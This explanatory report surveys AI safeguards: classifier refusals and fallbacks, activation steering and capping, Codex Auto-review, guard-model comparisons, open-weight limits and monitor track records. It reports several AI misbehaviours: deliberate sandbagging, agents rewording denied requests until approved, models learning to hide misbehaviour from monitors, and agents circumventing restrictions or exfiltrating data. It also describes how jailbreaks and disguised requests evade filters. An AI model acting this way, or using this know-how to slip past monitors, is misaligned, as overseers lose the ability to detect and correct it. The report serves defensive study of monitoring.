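The simplest response is to withhold the answer. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks a request that another company's software sends through Anthropic's API, the software receives an empty reply marked as a refusal. It comes with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a short explanation that the software can display.

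If an output classifier flags a reply partway through, the reply stops, and Anthropic advises developers to discard the unfinished text. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* says the developer's software must also remove or rephrase the turn that caused the stop, or the refusals will continue. In Managed Agents, another way of running Claude, the session goes idle, according to *Handle streaming refusals*.

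If a classifier wrongly flags the airline's agent at two in the morning, the passenger's refund may stay half finished until the airline's software retries it or a member of staff notices. A false alarm can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for any text it has already streamed. In three categories, including biology, it charges for the request even if the model wrote nothing. Anthropic says that charging for these requests disrupts large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest in these categories.

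### Passing the request to a less capable model

A *fallback* gives the user an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this safeguard in June 2026. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners because of the harm it could do if misused.

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default. When it happens, the user sees a notice, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If a user turns fallback off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Companies that use the API have to turn fallback on themselves. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour.

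The table combines the API documentation with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| Flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 answers |
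| Development of frontier language models | An Opus model answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Opus 4.8 at launch; the API now recommends no fallback | Blocked | Blocked |

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 reroutes most cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's help page describes a narrower rule, under which Opus 5.5 may reroute requests to write exploits or break into systems, but users can still have it scan source code for weaknesses.

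The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback.

At launch, fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The rate varied widely between users because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task.

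In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*). The trigger rate on one coding benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*.

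Anthropic gives no comparable figure for Opus 5.5 and says only that most requests don't trigger a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the same cyber policy as Opus 5's, but with a temporarily wider safety margin, so Opus 5.5's cyber classifiers probably raise more false alarms than Opus 5's.

A false alarm disrupts the user less if the system falls back to a weaker model than if it refuses, because the user still gets an answer. An attacker also gets an answer, so the fallback only protects people if the weaker model can't be used to do serious harm in the same field. Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

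### Changing the model's activations

Anthropic also originally planned a hidden safeguard for Fable 5. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Possible methods included rewriting the prompt, small trained changes to the model and *steering vectors*, which change the model's activations. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

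Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or test it fairly. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* calls the safeguard deliberate sandbagging (intentional underperformance) and argues that companies should guarantee how they run a model as seriously as they specify its behaviour. If a visible fallback is triggered by mistake, the user can complain or rephrase the question, but someone who receives a quietly worsened answer may rely on it. Anthropic gave way within days and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback, according to the 11 June changelog entry in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

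Steering itself is a simple operation. With *h* for the activation at some token, *v* for a direction that researchers have linked to a behaviour, and α for the strength,

h ← h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. The change applies at every token, even when the model wasn't about to do anything wrong.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents how far it is acting as its usual helpful assistant. They had three open-weight models answer 240 questions both normally and while playing 275 characters, such as a jester or an oracle. They calculated the *Assistant Axis* by subtracting the average activation across the characters from the average in the normal answers.

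In a further test, jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies. The models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it towards something harmless, and some refused slightly more often.

*Activation capping* intervenes only when the model has moved too far from its usual position:

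h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the dot product, which gives the activation's position along the axis if *v* has length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If *v* = (1, 0) and τ = 2, an activation of (1, 3) is one unit too low, so the formula raises it to (2, 3). An activation of (4, 3) is already above the minimum and stays the same, whereas steering with α = 1 would move it to (5, 3).

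Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded answers. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

This reduction is useful but a weak defence on its own. If 65% to 89% of attacks work beforehand, a 60% cut leaves about 26% to 35% still working. The researchers also chose the best layers and threshold using the same kinds of test that produced these figures, so the figures may slightly overstate the reduction.

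Capping may help more with conversations that go wrong without any attack. In simulated conversations, the models drifted from the Assistant persona when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature, but stayed close to it during coding. In one case, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

The four benchmarks don't test fiction, where a novelist may want the model to take on an unpleasant voice. The threshold is also close to the average position of ordinary Assistant replies, so capping probably alters many harmless replies a little. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds set on English text don't transfer to other languages. If a language's normal replies fall below the English threshold, capping will keep changing them even when nothing is wrong.

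Lu and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models, not in a product. In May 2024 Anthropic let the public use a steered model, Golden Gate Claude, for about a day, but as a demonstration rather than a safeguard. The hidden limits on Fable 5 may have used steering as a safeguard, but this is unconfirmed, because the system card named steering only as one possible method.

### Holding an agent's action for review

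With agents, a service can also stop a tool call before it takes effect. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, keeps it off the network. When it needs to go further, it has to ask for approval. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*, lists five triggers:

- commands that need more permissions than the sandbox allows
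- network requests that the sandbox blocks
- changes to files outside the permitted folders
- calls to outside tools that the user's settings mark for approval
- requests to visit a new website through the browser

The user is the default reviewer, but frequent requests for approval create risks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that frustrated users switch off the sandbox, approve commands they don't understand, or write approval rules that are far too broad. For example, a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent do almost anything.

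OpenAI's alternative is Auto-review, released in April 2026, in which a second agent decides whether the action should run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their results, and the proposed action. The list doesn't mention the agent's private reasoning. Leaving it out would prevent the reviewer from being persuaded by excuses in it, but also from seeing any admission of wrongdoing there.

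Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, people would have had to answer 720 requests instead of 3. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false alarm often diverts the agent without stopping it. OpenAI automatically ends the run after repeated denials. If an agent has worked unattended for hours, stopping it by mistake can waste much of that time.

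Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved themselves. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been flagged correctly, because users may have approved actions they shouldn't have.

On artificial test cases, it denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads, but the rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included deletions and data tampering. They attribute the drop mainly to cases that were not serious enough to block.

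Trębacz and colleagues warn that red-teamers misled Auto-review into approving some commands. Auto-review also never checks what an agent does inside the sandbox, and a scheming agent could make a harmful request look routine. OpenAI therefore doesn't leave approval of the most dangerous actions to the agent's judgement. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex must always get approval before calling an outside tool if the tool's maker has labelled the action destructive. This rule doesn't cover destructive actions that the maker hasn't labelled.

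### Restricting accounts and vetting users

If the same account keeps triggering monitors, the provider can warn the user, ask for proof of identity or close the account. A single flag is poor evidence for a ban. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, only 95 of about 1,095 flags were correct. If each flag came from a different account, banning them all would remove about ten innocent users for every guilty one. A ban does even more harm if the account belongs to a business. Banning the airline over one passenger's messages would cut off every other passenger too.

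A provider therefore needs to look at several conversations before it acts, which requires stored records. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. It doesn't require this for general access to Opus 5, so a later review has nothing to examine if the customer keeps no records. Anthropic also says it is working to add "account trust signals" to its safeguards, but its help page doesn't list the signals.

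Identity checks can also widen access. A request to write an exploit is much more likely to be legitimate if it comes from a verified security company, even if the text is identical to an attacker's. The base rate of harm is lower among verified users, so by the earlier formula for precision, a larger share of the classifier's flags on their requests would be false alarms, and a looser rule makes sense for them.

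Anthropic runs two such schemes. Its Cyber Verification Program gives approved companies and researchers a version of Opus 5 with fewer security restrictions, though it doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations looser biology safeguards for their internal research. Anthropic also released Mythos 5 first to security partners, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Vetting reduces false alarms for the people who suffer most from them, but an attacker with a stolen password, or a malicious employee, then gets the wider access too.

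### Delay or prevention

The more actions a synchronous check covers, the longer users wait. If Auto-review took five seconds per action, checking all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot would add almost 14 hours of waiting, while checking only the 720 that left the sandbox would add one hour. A person reviewing those 720 at one minute each would take 12 hours. The other actions can go unchecked because the sandbox limits the harm they can do.

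An asynchronous check avoids delaying the action, but if it raises a flag after the action has happened, the service can only limit the damage, for instance by ending the run, revoking a password or closing the account. It is sensible to hold actions that are hard to reverse until they have been checked, and to review the rest afterwards. An airline, for example, could check a refund before paying it and review a conversation about baggage the next day.

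*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes an asynchronous check that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system appends a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, and gives a priority score for human review. This takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only needs to write a few more tokens.

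On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. A 1% false positive rate is far too high for automatic blocking, but reviewers can use the priority scores to decide which flagged conversations to read first.

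The method is meant to detect misuse by users. It would be a much less convincing check for misalignment, because the model writing the report might hide its own behaviour.

### Keeping monitors out of training

A developer could also lower a model's reward whenever a monitor flags a training episode. As with penalties on the chain of thought, the model may then learn to hide its misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

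In this invented example, a model misbehaves in 1,000 training episodes and the monitor catches 900. In the second row, training removes 95% of the misbehaviour the monitor can catch and leaves the rest unchanged. In the third row, the model has also learned to misbehave undetected in 200 more episodes.

| | Flagged | Missed | Total | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on verdicts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
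| Detectable misbehaviour falls | 45 | 100 | 145 | 31% |
| Some of it also becomes hidden | 45 | 300 | 345 | 13% |

The model misbehaves less in both cases, which is the argument for training this way. But the monitor's recall drops sharply even in the second row, where the model has learned no new way to hide its misbehavior. The number of flags falls by 95% in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell the cases apart.

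OpenAI says this is why it leaves rewards unchanged after a flag and tries to keep graders from reading the chain of thought. Using verdicts to improve other monitors doesn't create the same pressure, because the monitored model receives no reward or penalty. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers in this way.

A milder version of the problem can occur within a single run, without any training. Auto-review gives the agent a reason for each denial, and the agent could use these reasons to reword the same request until the reviewer accepts it. To guard against this, OpenAI monitors for such attempts and ends a run after repeated denials.

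## How filters are packaged with released models

Anthropic and OpenAI build monitors for their own models. A company such as the airline usually gets its filters from someone else, either as part of a hosted model service or as separate software that it has to connect itself. The packaging determines who can turn a filter off, who decides what it blocks and who sees what it flags.

### Filters in hosted services

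Microsoft's Azure cloud runs models from OpenAI and other developers, with filters on by default. Microsoft says its classifiers cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. In Microsoft's *Default content safety policies*, the threshold is medium for both prompts and replies, so low-severity text gets through.

As of early 2025, Microsoft let every customer make the filters stricter or more lenient, but required approval to turn them partly or fully off (*How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*). Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft wasn't accepting new ones. For everyone else, the most lenient setting still blocked high-severity text (*How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*).

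The default filter settings sometimes block legitimate messages containing personal information, which airline passengers often send, according to a reply on Microsoft's support forum. The reply recommends creating a custom filter with different thresholds and applying it only to the affected product.

Azure also checks for jailbreaks and for copyrighted text or code. These checks are on by default too, but customers can turn them off without asking Microsoft. In certain uses, though, customers must keep some of them on to be covered by the Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft's promise to defend customers against some copyright claims.

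Microsoft may also see the flags. It looks for patterns of abuse across a customer's traffic, such as how often harmful content appears and how severe it is. If a team manager approves their access, authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts and replies, which could include a passenger's message to the airline.

Amazon and Google leave more to the customer. Amazon's hosted model service, Bedrock, offers filters called Guardrails, but they do nothing until the customer configures them and attaches them to its requests. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for recent Gemini models, although customers cannot turn off its blocks on content such as child sexual abuse material. An airline that moved its agent from Azure to another cloud could lose most of its filtering without anyone deciding to remove it.

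### Filters that the deployer connects

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free, separate service. A developer sends it text and receives scores for a fixed list of harm categories. It doesn't block anything itself, so the developer's own software determines how to act on the scores. The endpoint checks only the messages that this software sends.

Guard models are filters that run on the deployer's own machines. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian are all separate downloads, so installing one of these companies' chat models doesn't also install its guard model.

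The developer of a guard usually sets its policy. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) lists 14 hazard categories for Llama Guard 3 and four for ShieldGemma: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no policy of its own, so *TWGuard* (2026) used Llama Guard's policy when comparing it with other guards. Test scores for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore partly reflect the policy the tester chose.

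Some guards also inherit licence terms from the model they are built on. NVIDIA built its Nemotron 3.5 guard on Google's Gemma 3 partly because Gemma's terms allow both research and commercial use, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*.

An older approach put the filter inside the model's code. In August 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion with a *safety checker*, which compared each finished image with a short list of sexual concepts and replaced any match with a black image. The list came only as vectors of numbers, so users couldn't read which concepts it was meant to block. The checker was on by default, but it ran on the user's computer, and anyone could disable it.

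A *guardrail framework* connects several checks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets a developer place checks on the user's input, retrieved documents, tool calls and the reply. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection, a monitor for an agent's reasoning, and a scanner for insecure code.

This is useful because prompt injection, like jailbreaks, may call for a different filter from content moderation. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard, a small detector built for prompt injection, caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%, but the researchers had asked those models to look for harmful content, not injected instructions. The airline could use a guard model for passengers' messages and a detector like PIGuard for the emails and web pages its agent reads.

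The table compares the forms. "Deployer" means the company that runs the product, in this case the airline.

| Form and example | Default | Who can switch it off | Who sets the policy | Who sees the flags | Licence or contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted filter: Azure | On | Deployer for optional checks; main filters need Microsoft's approval | Microsoft sets categories, deployer sets thresholds | Deployer; Microsoft staff may review | Copyright cover requires some checks |
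| Hosted filter: Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Off until configured | Deployer | Deployer, using Amazon's categories and its own banned topics | Deployer | Amazon's service terms |
| Hosted filter: Gemini | Adjustable filters off for recent models; fixed blocks on | Deployer, except for the fixed blocks | Google sets categories, deployer sets thresholds | Deployer and Google | Google's usage rules |
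| Moderation service: OpenAI's endpoint | Runs only when called | Deployer | OpenAI sets categories, deployer chooses the response | Deployer; OpenAI processes the text | OpenAI's terms; no charge |
| Guard model: Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian | Separate download | Whoever runs it | Mostly the guard's developer | Whoever runs it | Meta's and Google's own licences for the first two; Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, for the others |
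| Bundled checker: Stable Diffusion (2022) | On | Anyone running the code | The model's developers | Only the user | Licence banned certain harmful uses |
| Framework: NeMo Guardrails, LlamaFirewall | Runs the checks that the deployer configures | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Open source; connected models keep their own licences |

### How the guard models compare

Many published comparisons of guard models come from groups with their own guard to promote. For example, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares 14 models and settings on English prompts and ranks its own model first. Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are more independent.

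Waibl and colleagues used 1,100 plainly harmful requests and 300 plainly harmless ones. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts in English and Chinese, and on the reasoning and answers that four open-weight models produced in response. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones.

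In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from Waibl and colleagues, the next two from Wu and colleagues, and the last two from Young. A dash means the study didn't test that model.

| Model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | F1 on prompts | F1 on reasoning | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 75.7% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
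| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | – | – | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.5% | 0.3% | 86.4% | 59.6% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 87.0% | 79.6% | – | – |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 74.1% | 2.3% | – | – | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 66.5% | 50.7% | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 49.4% | 53.9% | 66.2% | 27.6% |

Qwen3Guard does well on familiar prompts in all three studies, and Llama Guard 4 misses a lot of unsafe content in both studies that include it. But Wu and colleagues' labels may favour models from the Qwen family, because one of the three language models that voted on what counted as unsafe belongs to it. People intervened only when no model in the majority could quote the text to support its verdict.

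The studies disagree about ShieldGemma. Waibl and colleagues found that the 2B version missed more than four in five harmful requests and never raised a false alarm. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged a large share of harmless text. ShieldGemma's four categories don't cover all 11 kinds of harm in Waibl and colleagues' test, but that wouldn't explain the false alarms Wu and colleagues found. The instructions given to the model may matter more. When Young tried seven instruction templates, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. A deployer who uses ShieldGemma with a different template may get very different results from those in a published test.

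The near-zero false positive rates in the second column are also easy to misread, because they depend on the prompts tested. PolyGuard, a guard from Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 0.3% of Waibl and colleagues' harmless requests but 9.1% of Wu and colleagues' safe prompts, which include real conversations from WildChat. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on an AI chip that also presents guards built by the chip's developers, reports that two Qwen3Guard models and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of its harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8%. A deployer should expect a rate above 0.3%, and can measure it only by running the guard on its own traffic.

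Qwen3Guard lets the deployer choose how cautious to be. It labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and in *strict* mode the controversial label counts as harmful. Its 94.9% catch rate comes from strict mode, and in *loose* mode it would have caught 82.3%. According to *OpenGuardrails*, neither mode is better overall. On ToxicChat, the 8B model had an F1 of 82.8% in loose mode and 68.9% in strict mode, but on Aegis it had 76.0% in loose mode and 91.4% in strict mode. The two modes' averages over six tests were almost identical. Deployers would draw the line between acceptable and harmful text in different places, as ToxicChat and Aegis evidently do.

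Young's results on new prompts are the strongest reason not to rely on published scores. The prompts present harmful requests as legitimate ones, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy on them was 57 percentage points lower than on the public prompts. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on public test prompts, but can't prove it.

The two sets of prompts aren't directly comparable, because 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, while the public set includes hundreds of harmless ones. This difference matters little for Qwen3Guard, which, based on Young's totals, caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the new ones. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it explains nearly all of the drop in accuracy from 51.1% to 24.8%, since the model caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. The new set is also small, and Young wrote its prompts expecting them to be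 hard to detect.

Young also found that two guards sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them. An automatic check flagged such answers in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and 11.1% from an older Granite Guardian. The way Young ran the models may be partly responsible, since the same Nemotron guard caught 87.6% of harmful requests in tests by Waibl and colleagues but only 44.8% of harmful prompts in Young's. Whatever the cause, a deployer's software should accept only a valid verdict from a guard and never pass the guard's text on to a user.

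A guard's explanation doesn't necessarily make its verdict easier to check. Wu and colleagues compared the evidence that three families of guards cited with the passages that the labelling models had quoted. The best guard's overlap score was only 14.9%, so a reviewer can't rely on the explanation to identify the harmful passage.

Results across languages are inconsistent. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) collects scores that developers reported for their own guards. In that collection, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 77.6% over 17 languages, against 83.6% and 86.2% on two English tests. But in Wu and colleagues' test, 17 of the 18 guards did better on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 92.3% in Chinese and 87.3% in English. In Alibaba's own test, reported in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same guard scored lower in Chinese than in English in both modes. The choice of test material apparently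 affects scores as much as the language does.

A filter's cost per request depends on how heavily it is used. Waibl and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard 8B on rented hardware and calculated a cost of about $129 per million requests when it handled them one at a time and $4 when it processed many together. A deployer with little traffic could pay more per request than either figure, because a rented processor costs the same when it is idle. For many deployers, the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, is probably the better buy. It caught 92.7% of harmful requests and flagged 0.7% of harmless ones, for about a fifth of the larger version's batched cost.

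### Why open weights weaken a filter

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that releasing filters alongside an open-weight model can be very valuable, but that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. The filter is a separate program, and the model works just as well without it. A better filter doesn't solve this problem, because a user who wants to cause harm can remove it instead of evading it.

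A company that offers a model only through its own service can check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its rules. Casper and colleagues point out that developers generally can't do any of this once people run copies of a model on their own machines. A licence may still forbid harmful uses, but the developer gets no alert when someone breaks it.

Open releases are also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after people outside the company found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, and people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Openly released guard models have the same problem. When Anthropic retrains the classifier on its own service, every customer gets the new version, but a deployer running an old copy of Llama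 Guard is left with that copy's faults until they replace it.

Safety training offers limited backup, because users can remove it too. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Combining a classifier with the model's own refusals protects a downloaded model much less than a hosted one, because an attacker can remove both once and share the result. In a hosted service, the attacker has to get past both on every request.

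For this reason, Casper and colleagues concentrate on safeguards that are harder to remove. One is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A recent filtering method used less than 1% as much compute as training the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. In some studies, filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

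Another option is to release a model in stages. The developer first offers limited access through its own service and monitors for unexpected uses. If it finds a serious problem, it can change its safeguards or cancel the open release. The developer can no longer monitor use after it publishes the weights.

### What deployers and hosts can still do

The argument about disabling filters concerns people who control the model, which the airline's passengers don't. If the airline runs an open-weight model on its own servers behind a guard, a passenger can try to get past the guard but can't switch it off, just as with a closed model. A free guard gives an honest deployer protection that it might not have the staff or data to build.

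Hosts can go further and make a filter compulsory. A company that runs open-weight models for others controls the servers, so its customers can't remove a check it enforces. Azure's built-in filter shows this is technically straightforward. A determined customer can switch to a less strict host or download the model and run it themselves, but either option takes more effort than changing a setting, and running a large model requires expensive hardware.

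Some model developers give deployers more help with filtering than others. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has released several guards, and Meta, Google, IBM and OpenAI have each released at least one. The three independent comparisons included no guards from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) or Z.ai (which makes GLM). Those companies may still offer filters, but deployers using their models would probably have to choose a guard from another company.

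Waibl and colleagues also tested Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model from Mistral, by asking it whether each text was harmful. It caught 92.9% of harmful requests and 96.1% of harmful replies, about as many as the best guards. But it wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless replies, so it would suit a first check better than automatic blocking.

Open weights also let deployers monitor a model in ways a closed service usually doesn't, such as by reading its full chain of thought. Existing guards aren't very good at judging this reasoning, though. The 18 guards in Wu and colleagues' test had an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on final answers and 66.3% on reasoning. A model may work through a dangerous request in its reasoning before refusing it, and a guard trained on prompts and answers has few examples of such text in its training data.

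The deployer of an open-weight model can also read its activations and train its own probes on them. The airline could collect examples of fraudulent refund requests and train a probe to detect them, which no general guard does. A customer of a closed model can't do this, because the developer doesn't give out activations. An open-weight model also stays the same until the deployer replaces it, so an update can't break the probe without warning.

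*PGuard* (2026) describes a ready-made filter of this kind, which uses signals from inside the open-weight model it protects. In its developers' own test on prompts in several languages, the filter reached an F1 of 0.835, slightly below the 0.869 of the best separate guard. On one test that combined images with text, it scored 0.788, much higher than Llama Guard 4's 0.509.

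## The record of monitors in use

Almost every figure on how monitors perform in real use comes from the companies that run them. Outsiders have tested the monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic, and were the first to notice a few incidents. Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling its own agents proposes three measures of monitoring, which Diario TI lists as coverage, detection capability and response time. These measures help to distinguish between a monitor that never ran, one that missed the misbehaviour, and an alert that nobody acted on, which all need different repairs.

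### Misuse

In 2025 three developers switched on stronger safeguards against help with biological weapons: Anthropic in May with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent, and Google in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. They acted as a precaution because they could no longer rule out serious help based on their tests, though none had shown that its model could enable a novice to make a weapon.

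Public evidence that these safeguards work comes mostly from red-teaming. Real attempts to build such weapons are presumably very rare, so even a complete log of blocked requests would contain few of them among many questions from students.

Sometimes the filters weren't running at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, and a case of unauthorized use on the same platforms. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip, not from a monitor, that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, with no classifier blocking biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights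 or customer data.

The best-known case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It said a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The operators passed the work off as legitimate security testing, a disguise that a classifier judging one exchange at a time is poorly suited to catching. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days tracing the operation and closing accounts as it identified them. It didn't report when the group first used Claude, so outsiders can't calculate how long the campaign ran before it was detected.

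Anthropic and OpenAI describe cases like this in periodic threat reports. The reports cover only users the companies caught, so they can't be used to estimate what share of misuse their monitors detect. An increase in reported cases could reflect more misuse or better monitoring.

Figures on wrongful refusals have a similar weakness. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% for its newest classifiers counts all refusals, including correct ones. A more informative figure comes from the retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, so most of what the old version had stopped was material that Anthropic was willing to allow.

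### Coding agents inside the companies

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on its monitoring of internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, or about seven a day, which is few enough for people to read every one. Many of these came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

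OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. How much this proves depends on how many there were. If a monitor catches all *n* reported cases, then with 95% confidence its recall on cases of that kind is at least

0.05^(1/n)

This gives 55% for five cases and 86% for 20. Employees also report what they can see, such as a deleted file, so these cases are probably easier to detect than average.

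Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million completed coding-agent tasks. According to Diario TI, the company found that most flagged events reflected misunderstandings or overeagerness, with no adversarial intent. Whether those flags count as false alarms depends on what the monitor is for. If the airline's agent pays a refund twice because it misread the rules, flagging the payment is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect disloyal agents, but correct if it is meant to detect unauthorised payments. DeepMind later based a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of its agents, on the prototype.

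Anthropic reviews most internal use after the fact, with monitors that are weaker models than the ones they check. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary on a personal website, gives Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview. The monitors detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 100 completions per million, and unauthorised data transfers and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two per million each. If they caught only half of the cases, the true rates would be twice the detected ones.

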